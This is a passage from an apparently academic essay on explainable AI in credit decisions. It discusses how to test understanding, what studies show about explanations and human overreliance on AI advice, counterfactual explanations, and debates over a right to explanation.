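The choice of cases matters as much as the type of question. If the lender refuses 80% of applicants, a reader who always predicts refusal will be right 80% of the time on a random sample. Chromik and colleagues avoided this by choosing borrowers with predicted risks ranging from 0% to 100%. A reader can also pass by using common sense, without understanding the model. Most people would guess that a high earner with no missed payments gets the loan. A good test therefore needs cases in which the model does something a sensible person wouldn't expect. Some of Chromik's participants called the model illogical when they came across such cases.

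Self-report is the only measure in the table that has no correct answer. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) treats understanding as an ability and the sense of understanding as something separate that often doesn't match it, and suggests that scientists may suffer from the illusion too. If that is right, a self-rating measures something different from the other three measures, rather than the same thing less accurately.

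### What a rule based on the feeling would reward

Suppose a regulator approved any explanation whose readers rated their understanding at 4 or higher on average. Chromik's explanations would have passed with both groups, but so would the table of predictions without explanations, which averaged 4.33. If the regulator had asked the moderated participants to rate their understanding a few minutes later, after they had written down what they knew, the same explanations would have failed with an average of 3.95.

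A lender would soon learn to ask for ratings early, before its readers had thought much. It would also learn which letters make people feel that they understand. One letter might say, "You missed a payment, and a reliable payment record is important to us." Another might set out the points, including the two different penalties. The shorter letter would probably get better ratings, because nothing in it would confuse the reader. But with only that letter, she would have to guess at every question in the table that has a correct answer.

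A lender can exploit this gap with a true explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a lender tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for a smaller loan. The lender doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her if she were a man. She might well feel that she understands the decision. Martens and colleagues worry that explanations like this create an illusion of accountability, in which the real reasons escape scrutiny because an explanation exists.

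Letters tailored to each reader would make matters worse. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* lists the risk that personalisation becomes persuasion. A company that tested thousands of wordings and kept the ones with the highest ratings would be selecting for persuasion, even if no one intended it.

### Acceptance, dignity and the courage to complain

The feeling of understanding may be worth something even when it is mistaken. Martens and colleagues list acceptance of a system and customer satisfaction among the main purposes of explaining it. People who feel that a decision makes sense may be less upset by it and more willing to accept it. A baffling letter from a lender may make a person feel treated as a number, which a clear letter might avoid.

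The argument from acceptance works only if people accept the right decisions. If the missed payment in the applicant's file was an error and the letter satisfies her, she loses the loan because she doesn't challenge the mistake. To support the argument, researchers would have to show people both correct and incorrect refusals and find that the feeling of understanding makes them more willing to accept the correct ones without making them equally willing to accept the incorrect ones. Otherwise the feeling only reduces complaints, which benefits the lender but doesn't justify a law.

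The argument from dignity is more appealing, but people probably don't value the feeling itself. If the applicant found out a year later that the lender had made up its clear and courteous reasons, she would presumably feel insulted, as most people would. That would mean she wanted the true reasons, as Fleisher holds, and that her feeling of understanding mattered because she took it as a sign that she had them. An experiment could test this by giving people equally clear letters, some true and some false, and later telling them which they had received. The argument would gain support if the people with false letters still thought the lender had treated them with respect.

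A better reason to care about the feeling of understanding is that people act on it. An applicant who has correctly spotted the error in her file but doubts her reading of the letter may never complain. So a regulator should check whether people's confidence matches what they know. Chromik and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer, and a test of refusal letters could do the same. Suppose that 70% of readers answer correctly with either of two letters. With the first letter, the other 30% say they aren't sure, so they might call the lender. With the second, they are certain of their wrong answers. The first letter is clearly better, although both have the same score.

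A letter might even correct its readers' overconfidence. In Chromik's study, 85% of the moderated participants and 69% of the others agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. Wilson found that people who had discovered how little they knew about some devices still rated themselves somewhat lower a week later. The lender could print a question or two in its letter, with the answers on the back. The questions should be optional, because few applicants would want a quiz after a refusal, but an applicant who answered wrongly would still have a chance to correct her misunderstanding.

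### One score for each ability

The claim that understanding can be tested holds up reasonably well, since researchers can measure whether people understand a model and the results can contradict what people say about themselves. But forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and fault finding each measure a different ability, so a good result on one is limited evidence about the others. Tests in other subjects have the same limitation. Buschmeier and colleagues describe learners of English who can correctly put any sentence into the "-ing" form but don't know when to use it. These learners would seem fluent on a test where they only had to convert sentences.

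A regulator can use one test to certify that, say, 80% of ordinary readers could tell from a letter which error in their records would have changed the decision, but one test isn't enough to certify that the letter is "understandable". The regulator should also score different abilities separately. If a test has eight prediction questions and two about finding a fault, a letter could score 80% without helping any reader find a fault, which is the ability that matters most to someone who wants to contest a refusal.

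## How explanations change the decisions of people who use AI advice

Rules on human oversight, including Article 14 of the AI Act, assume that people who understand a system can correct it. Applied to explanations, the assumption is that a loan officer who sees why the system recommends a refusal will follow the recommendation when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. For this to hold, explanations have to help her tell good advice from bad, not just make her agree more often.

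Researchers usually test how explanations change people's decisions by using cases with known answers. Some participants decide alone, some see an AI system's recommendation, and others see the recommendation with an explanation.

### The average over 33 studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants in all the studies chose between fixed options, and Haag compared the share of decisions they got right.

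| People with explained advice compared with... | Participants | Standardized difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| people with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| people with AI advice but no explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

A standardized difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If people working alone get 70% of cases right, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.52 would raise that to about 75%. With the same standard deviation, a difference of 0.09 would add less than one correct decision in a hundred. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice does better than about 70% of people with no help, but only about 54% of people with the advice alone. The second figure would be 50% if explanations had no effect.

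The 0.52 is the combined benefit of the advice and the explanations, and the advice seems to account for most of it.

Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, including how it assigned people to groups and whether it dropped participants afterwards. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from -0.01 to 0.15. An earlier, smaller analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions.

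The differences between types of explanation were not statistically significant, so they don't show that officers should get feature attributions over other types. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactual explanations -0.02, with an interval of -0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactuals.

Haag's analysis covers classification but not tasks like estimating a price, and it measures accuracy but not how long people took or what they learned. It also excludes experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, so it can't show whether explanations helped anyone understand the model.

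An average effect close to zero can also result from two large effects that cancel out. Suppose an officer decides 100 cases with a system that is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, she follows 85% of the right recommendations and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, so she gets 68 + 12 = 80 cases right. With explanations, she follows 90% of the right ones but rejects only 40% of the wrong ones, so she gets 72 + 8 = 80 right. Her accuracy hasn't changed, but she is now much less likely to correct the system when it wrongly recommends refusing an applicant.

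### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI was far better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51% right, the AI got 87%, and people with the AI's help got 75%. When the gap is that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI will raise their accuracy, but using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

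They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, so the combination beat both. When LIME also highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, they got 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

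On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people caught somewhat more of the AI's mistakes with explanations than without, perhaps because most people found those mistakes easy to spot. Poor explanations can't be the whole problem, since replacing LIME's highlights with an expert's didn't significantly improve accuracy.

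Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People then followed the uncertain AI less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. One difficulty is that an uncertain AI is still often right. In each set of reviews, it was correct on 18 of the 25 shown with these arguments, so a reader who just became more suspicious could easily lose more correct answers than she gained.

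In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked at trust and responsibility as possible reasons why an explanation might make people accept a wrong answer. Two hundred people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000 and could change their answers after seeing an AI's advice. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. On average, participants gave up a correct answer for wrong advice about once and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times.

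Participants who received explanations found the system more transparent. Those who found it more transparent tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with following wrong advice more often. But among people with similar levels of trust and views on responsibility, those who found the system more transparent tended to follow wrong advice less often.

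This would explain why studies disagree, but only the explanations were assigned at random. The attitudes come from a survey after the task, so they may not have caused the behaviour. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and switching to a wrong answer was only 0.105, which could be chance in a group of 200. The idea about responsibility is still worth testing with real loan officers, because an officer who feels the system has already justified the refusal may see less need to justify it herself.

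### Apartments with too many bathrooms

If post-hoc explanations persuade people too easily, a lender might show its officers the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this approach in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the model's formula, in which every bathroom added $350,000 and every square foot added $1,000. Others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so the groups differed mainly in how the model was presented.

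In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-fact model's formula guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. On average, participants would have done better by accepting the model's prediction than by adjusting it.

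The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, making it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

So the formula made people better at forward simulation and worse at finding faults. An officer could have the same problem with the woman whose file wrongly showed zero years at her address after she renewed her lease. After checking that "Income +6, address 0, missed payment -5" adds up to 1, the officer may feel that she has checked the whole decision and miss the address error.

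Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. People who could simulate the model well had also just written down a price that was too high, which may have influenced their own estimate. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting its errors. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, but people who saw the formula did worse. The difference essentially disappeared when people saw a red warning about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

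The fourth experiment is the better evidence for distraction because it assigned the warning at random and removed the guessing. It also suggests a remedy, which is for a lender's software to flag any file in which the years at an address drop from six to zero. But someone has to think of that problem first, and a flag for one kind of oddity won't help with another.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

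Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely work through each explanation. Instead, people form a general impression of the AI's competence, which an explanation can improve whatever it contains. Doctors similarly make hasty diagnoses, and hospitals have tried checklists and compulsory pauses to make them reconsider.

In this experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice and missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

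| Design | Chose the right ingredient, all meals | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Designs that encouraged people to think first | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When people were encouraged to think first, the share of the AI's errors that they corrected more than tripled. But people with no AI did far better on the same meals, so wrong advice still made people much less accurate. Overall accuracy was almost the same for both ways of presenting the advice.

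The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A bank that let its officers' preferences decide which version of its software to use might therefore pick the one that makes them least likely to catch errors. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, only people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited significantly when the AI was wrong.

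All the designs with AI advice included explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether thinking first would work equally well without them. A lender could easily test this by having officers record their own view of each application before the score appears, then showing an explanation with only half of the scores.

### Loans, hiring and stated confidence

More recent experiments have compared explanations with something much simpler, the AI's estimate of how likely it is to be right. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's prediction, confidence and general accuracy, and four saw the same information plus one of four kinds of explanation.

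High stated confidence more than tripled the odds that a participant would agree with the AI. Feature attributions did not significantly raise accuracy. Counterfactual explanations did slightly better. Cau and Spano say these explanations improved accuracy overall, but the result missed the strict threshold they had set in advance, and direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences. The case for giving loan officers counterfactual explanations is therefore weak.

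A second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), reanalysed decisions by 146 people from the loan task and 96 from a similar hiring task. It compared explanations of the individual decision with general descriptions of the model's rules. When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct human decision by 2.83, and an explanation of the individual decision multiplied them by 1.46. For someone who starts with a 50% chance of being right, that chance would rise to about 74% with high confidence, or 59% with an explanation of the individual decision.

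Neither figure shows better judgment. When the AI is right, a person can be right by agreeing with it, so anything that persuades people to agree will appear to help. Everyone in this comparison also saw some explanation, so the 1.46 doesn't measure the benefit of having one. The paper reports that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual decisions helped people who dislike demanding mental work resist the AI's advice, but had the opposite effect on people who enjoy such work. This result rests on only 133 decisions, and I wouldn't design software around it.

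Stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's confidence scores before showing them, because the raw scores were unreliable, as they often are with neural networks. A regulator can at least check whether confidence matches accuracy. If a system reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 decisions, about 900 of them should be right.

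### From online studies to the workplace

Almost everyone in these experiments was a member of the public working online. The participants in Cau and Spano's loan task rated their experience of approving loans at 1.83 out of 5 on average. Buçinca and colleagues chose a task about meals partly because judges and clinicians are hard and expensive to recruit. Haag also searched for field experiments but reports no separate result for professionals.

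The evidence on medical decisions is thin and not very encouraging. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) lists a study of sepsis treatment in which feature attributions did not help people working with the AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues cite a study on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, explained advice raised people's score from 0.66 to 0.78, but the AI alone scored 0.81. Neither study shows how explanations would affect decisions on a busy ward.

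Errors could be easier or harder to catch in real work than in these experiments. An experienced loan officer knows things that aren't in the file and may have to answer for a bad decision, which should help her catch errors. But she will also see fewer of them. Matschak and colleagues took a model that was right about 98% of cars and tampered with its inputs until it was right about only half. With a model as accurate as the original, an officer would see one error in about 50 cases. She would also rarely find out that she had missed one, because an applicant she refuses never gets the chance to repay, whereas the participants who judged beer reviews learned the right answer after every review.

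Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that making doctors think first, through checklists and pauses at the moment of decision, improves their diagnoses more than teaching them about biases does, but that research wasn't about AI advice. A bank could get more direct evidence by mixing invented applications with known errors into its officers' normal work and comparing how many of the errors they catch with and without explanations.

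### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok argues that explanations help when they let the decision-maker check whether the AI's answer is right. Usually they describe how the AI reached its answer instead, which accounts for most of their failures. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall.

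Fok's paper lists 29 entries, one for each task in each study. In five of them, the explanation let people check the answer, and each time people and the AI did better together than either did alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough to produce that result without an explanation.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five maze experiments involving 731 people. How often people accepted the AI's wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. This suggests that people accept bad advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort, and that a better explanation can change that.

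The list is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok sorted the explanations after the results were known, so an explanation may have been classed as easy to check because it worked. But the theory also makes testable predictions. For example, if people have to decide which of three exits is nearest, drawing the shortest path to each exit should help them, but drawing the path to only one shouldn't help much.

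The list of points could help a loan officer a lot, because it gives her details to check. She can compare "address 0" with the six years on the woman's application form, and a missed payment with the bank's records. An officer who sees only a total of 1 has nothing to compare. But no explanation will let an officer check whether the woman will repay.

This also makes it hard to say when an officer has relied on the system too much. Fok imagines two identical loan applications that get the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If we judge by results, following the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok would instead judge the officer by whether she followed whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or her own judgment, given what she knew. A good photographer trusts a camera's automatic exposure most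 of the time but overrides it in snow. Similarly, an officer might override the system for applicants who have just moved across the street.

On this view, an explanation doesn't have to match the model's reasoning closely, as long as it helps someone check a particular answer. Such an explanation may be enough for the officer, but it isn't enough for the applicant, who has a right to know the procedure and principles the lender actually applied. A lender may therefore need to write two different explanations of the same decision.

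### Is accuracy the wrong measure?

A defender of explanations could object that all this evidence is about performance, and that people can understand a system better without making better decisions. The apartment experiments support this objection. People who saw the simple formula could better predict the model's output, which is a gain in understanding on most accounts, but their own price estimates were no more accurate.

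The objection defends the claim that explanations produce understanding, but it does little to support oversight rules. Article 14 calls for overseers to understand a system so that they can prevent harm. If they understand it better but catch no more of its errors, the rule hasn't achieved its purpose.

Overall accuracy is still a poor measure of oversight. The officer in the invented example got 80 cases right both with and without explanations, but she let through 12 of the system's 20 errors with them and 8 without. A test of oversight should therefore measure separately how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. It should also give more weight to the errors that do the most harm.

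Seeing inside the apartment model did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find its faults. They could tell from the formula that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments that fooled their participants. They had time to study the model and were looking for a weakness. A lender could have someone do the same before its officers start using a system, and then give the officers a short list of the cases it gets wrong. The list would probably help them more than a full set of reasons with every score.

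## Whether explanations let affected people act for themselves

The people in those experiments were judging somebody else's review, car or loan. The refused applicant is affected by the decision herself, so she needs an explanation that helps her do something about it.

### Informed self-advocacy

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. but never tell him the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't avoid punishment by obeying them, and he can't show that the court has made a mistake. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that opaque algorithms put many people in a broadly similar position. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model for evaluating teachers, and officials used it when deciding whom to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results. One of them, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify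 judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

Josef K. and the teachers lack what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, a group of abilities that let people represent their interests to those who make decisions about them and pursue those interests within the rules.

| Ability | What the loan applicant might do | Explanation she mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Representation: influencing the rules | Tell the lender or its regulator that the address rule is too harsh | Normative: the rule and the main reasons for it |
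| Agency: planning under the rules | Stay at her address for another year | Causal: the rule and what tends to bring about the results it rewards |
| Accountability: getting mistakes and unfairness corrected | Show that the missed payment was the bank's error | Normative: the rule and why the lender thinks it applied the rule properly |

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably object to.

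The interest in self-advocacy is important in hierarchies that people can't realistically leave. Those at the top make rules for everyone else, often without knowing much about those affected, and they can abuse their position. Nobody can opt out of the courts, and Vredenburgh treats private institutions the same way if they distribute goods that people can't do without. Credit can be one of these goods when people need it to pay for an education. An applicant could go to another lender, but she would have no real alternative if all lenders used the same score. Vredenburgh therefore thinks personalised explanations would matter less if a government required banks to use several scoring models.

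The causal explanation in this argument includes the lender's rule but consists mostly of general facts about what leads people to repay their loans. Suppose that recent movers default more often because moving uses up their savings. An applicant who knew this could become a better borrower by saving more. But the toy lender doesn't count savings and would still refuse her, so she would also need to know its rule. Vredenburgh expects such explanations to discourage gaming, since people learn to change what affects repayment. But the explanations may cost more than this argument assumes. A model can find that recent movers default more often without anyone knowing why, so the lender would have to pay for research that it doesn't need for its own decisions.

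Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations as well as evidence that something has gone wrong, even though the evidence is often easier to get. The example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a number of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father then filed a discrimination complaint against the companies, but his father was a retired lawyer. Without the employer's reasons for using the test, most people who heard that they had scored "red" wouldn't know what it was meant to measure or whether that had anything to do with the job, so they wouldn't know that they had grounds to complain.

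An accurate explanation may be too complex for a person to use, but simplifying it may leave out what she needs. A lender that tailored each explanatory letter to its recipient would have to collect a lot of information about people's lives. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rule behind a decision, and would give people free experts and advocates to help them use it. Welfare caseworkers already give this kind of help. When Indiana tried out automated welfare decisions, people received "failure to cooperate" notices, and a state senator complained that they no longer had a caseworker to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

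If the lender uses a neural network, the high-level description may have to come from a simpler model that imitates it, with the risks of any post-hoc explanation. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. When a high-stakes decision imposes harms or concerns something people are entitled to, the right to explanation excludes systems that give people no chance to learn how to satisfy the rules. For benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation can be enough if everyone is equally well placed to compete.

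In this argument, understanding matters because it lets people act. An explanation the applicant can't understand won't help her plan or complain, so explanations have to be intelligible as well as true. If she only wants the loan, a free adviser could do much of the understanding for her, but she has to judge for herself whether the rule is fair.

### The nearest file that gets the loan

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, also judged explanations by whether they help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a different result. They thought a counterfactual explanation could do all three without describing the inside of the model. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough.

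Most decisions have many counterfactuals, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one that changes the person's situation least. A program searches for a made-up file x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

"Arg min" means the x′ that makes the expression smallest. Here x is the applicant's real file, x′ is a made-up file, f(x′) is the model's result for the made-up file, y′ is the result she wants, and d measures how far apart the two files are. The squared term is zero if the made-up file gets the result she wants. The number λ sets how much weight the squared term has, and the program raises it until the result is close enough to y′. Among the files that meet this condition, the program chooses the one with the smallest d.

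For the toy lender, let f be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let y′ be 1. (If f were the score and y′ were 5, the formula would penalise a file with 7 points for exceeding the target.) Any one of these three changes would get the applicant the loan: €5,000 more income, a second year at her address, or no missed payment. The choice among them depends entirely on d.

Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure:

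d(x, x′) = the sum, over all inputs k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The measure divides the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adds up the results. To find the MAD for income, the lender takes the median income in its data, works out how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those gaps. A change in income therefore counts as small if it is much smaller than the typical gap. The measure also favours files that differ in only a few inputs, which keeps the letter short.

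Suppose the lender has data on five people.

| Input | The five values | Median | Gaps from the median, in order | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30, 35, 40, 50, 70 | 40 | 0, 5, 10, 10, 30 | 10 |
| Years at address | 1, 2, 6, 10, 15 | 6 | 0, 4, 4, 5, 9 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0 |

Another €5,000 of income has a distance of 5/10 = 0.5, and another year has a distance of 1/4 = 0.25, so the applicant will read in the letter that a second year would have been enough. Suppose another lender uses the same points rule in a university town, where the five people have been at their addresses for 0, 1, 1, 2 and 5 years. The MAD for years is now 1, so another year has a distance of 1, and the applicant will read that another €5,000 of income would have been enough. She and the rule are the same, but her explanation is different because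 other people move house more often.

| Change | New score | Distance, settled customers | Distance, university town | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 more income | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Look for a raise or a better job |
| A second year at the address | 7 | 0.25 | 1 | Wait |
| No missed payment | 9 | Undefined | Undefined | Nothing, unless the record is wrong |

Most of the five people have never missed a payment, so the MAD for missed payments is zero and the formula would divide by zero. A programmer has to substitute another number, and if that number is very small, the missed payment will never appear in the letter. Yet if the record is wrong, the applicant needs to hear about the missed payment more than anything else. If the record is right, she can't act on a counterfactual that removes it, because she can't go back and pay on time.

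The distance measure had a similar effect on real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their admission test scores and their race, which the data recorded only as black or white. They then looked for changes to each student's inputs that would have led to an average prediction. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28, a distance measure that ignored the inputs' different scales gave a grade average of 5.3 (outside the normal range), a test score of 28.9, and being white. The MAD measure gave an unchanged grade average, a test score of 33.5, and being white.

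A counterfactual that changes a student's race shows that the prediction depended on race, which could help the student contest it. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the result.

### Advice that assumes nothing else changes

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an applicant's file, but to act on it she has to change something in her life. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine what has to be true for the explanation to help her do that.

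First, the rest of her file has to stay the same while she makes the change. Suppose the letter tells her that €5,000 more income would have been enough, and she takes a better-paid job in another city. She now earns €45,000 but has spent no years at her address, so she scores 9 + 0 - 5 = 4, the same as before. The letter was true, but following it didn't improve her score because it left out what she had to keep the same. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example with income and time in a job. Someone who changes jobs for a higher salary loses credit for time in the old one, while someone who waits for a raise improves both figures and may need less extra income than the letter says.

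Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out how facts about a person affect one another. They say these effects are very hard to model, and that an important use of counterfactuals is to help people find errors in their data. This is a good defence when the applicant wants to contest a decision, because correcting a mistyped entry usually leaves the others unchanged. But it doesn't work well when she wants advice, because a new job can change several entries at once.

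Barocas and colleagues also object to measuring distance by the spread of the data. A year in a job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant, and a change that is easy for her may be nearly impossible for someone else. The advice may also clash with her other plans. For example, she may want a new job for its health insurance, while the lender prefers people who stay in their old one.

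Finally, the model has to behave predictably. If the toy lender raised its pass mark from 5 to 8 while the applicant waited, she would come back with 7 points and be refused again. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender would have to approve her anyway. That would protect her, but a cautious lender might respond by asking for more than it needs. She could also be refused for doing too much, since a model might favour people who have been in their job for two to four years and reject those who have stayed for five or more. Lenders also set interest rates, so a change that gets her approved may still leave her with an expensive loan.

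A lender could give better advice if it knew about a loan applicant's health, family and plans. But then she would have to give up her privacy to get help running her own life, which Barocas and colleagues call the autonomy paradox. People tell lawyers private things without becoming less free, but a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interest and a lender doesn't. The lender could give her the counterfactual that leads to the interest rate at which it earns most. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) likewise warn that the trend toward feasible, actionable explanations has ethical drawbacks and can lead to abuse.

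The free adviser that Vredenburgh proposes would be one way around the paradox. The applicant could tell the adviser about her life, and the adviser could look for the change that suits her. To do that, the adviser would need to see the rule or try out many files. Lenders would probably resist because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, enough counterfactuals reveal the model.

For someone who thinks she was unjustly refused a loan, even the best advice on getting one isn't the best explanation. Barocas and colleagues connect the "principal reasons" that US law requires lenders to give with procedural justice, because a person may need to know that the decision depended on something beyond her control.

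### More power to the applicant, more power over her

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual lets people achieve more, which political theorists call an increase in their "power-to". But the counterfactual also increases the institution's "power over" them, because the institution can now change what they do. The recipient gets an instruction without the reasons for it, so she can follow or ignore it but can't examine it. If she badly needs the result, she has little choice but to follow it.

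Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that sends counterfactuals to parents whose children an algorithm has rated as high risk. The agency might tell them to keep the house clean, stop drinking or move to another home if they want their child back. The parents would probably obey even if the advice made no sense to them. A caseworker can make the same demands, but parents can argue with a caseworker. Complying would also make the algorithm more accurate, which would make the system harder to reform. And the advice would imply that the parents were at fault, whatever was wrong with the system.

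This is a strong objection to sending people a single counterfactual and nothing else, but a weaker reason to tell them less. The toy lender already had the power to refuse the applicant before it sent her any letter, and she wouldn't be any freer if it hid how to get approved. If it gave her all three counterfactuals, the points rule and its reasons for the rule, she could examine the advice and decide for herself. Vredenburgh's proposal would give her much of this information.

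Unlike Vredenburgh, Pamuk asks for an explanation of the system rather than of individual decisions. In a system-level justification, officials must defend, in terms the public can follow, what they designed the system to achieve, how they trained it, how well it works, and how it distributes benefits and burdens among groups. People can then challenge them in hearings, in the press or in protests, using political standards of fairness that may go beyond existing law.

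In 2020 the UK government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades because the pandemic had forced it to cancel exams. The algorithm relied on each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Officials could truthfully have told such a student that a higher rank would have earned a better grade, but this counterfactual explanation would have hidden the unfairness. They instead explained that they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep overall results close to past averages. People could trace the pattern of grades to this choice, and they protested. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned, although, according to Pamuk, the algorithm was legal.

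Openness achieved less in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a risk score helps staff decide which reports about children to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside reviews. Researchers disagree about whether the tool discriminates against black or poor families. Pamuk complains that officials never publicly justified their goals and trade-offs to the people the tool affected most.

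In the toy loan example, a system-level justification would address why the rule is harder on recent movers, which the refusal letter leaves unexplained. The lender would have to say how many reliable borrowers it is willing to turn away to avoid one default, and who those borrowers are. But Pamuk is writing about governments, and a private lender doesn't answer to voters, so a regulator or legislature would have to demand the justification on borrowers' behalf.

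Public review of the points rule also wouldn't help an applicant with a mistake in her file. People could approve the rule without finding out that the lender had wrongly recorded a missed payment, so she needs information about her own case as well.

### Is there a general right to an explanation?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision or of a whole automated system. They also reject a version of the right based on public reason, the idea that those who use public power must offer reasons citizens could accept. They argue that these proposed rights are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from them. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to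 support something as weighty as a right.

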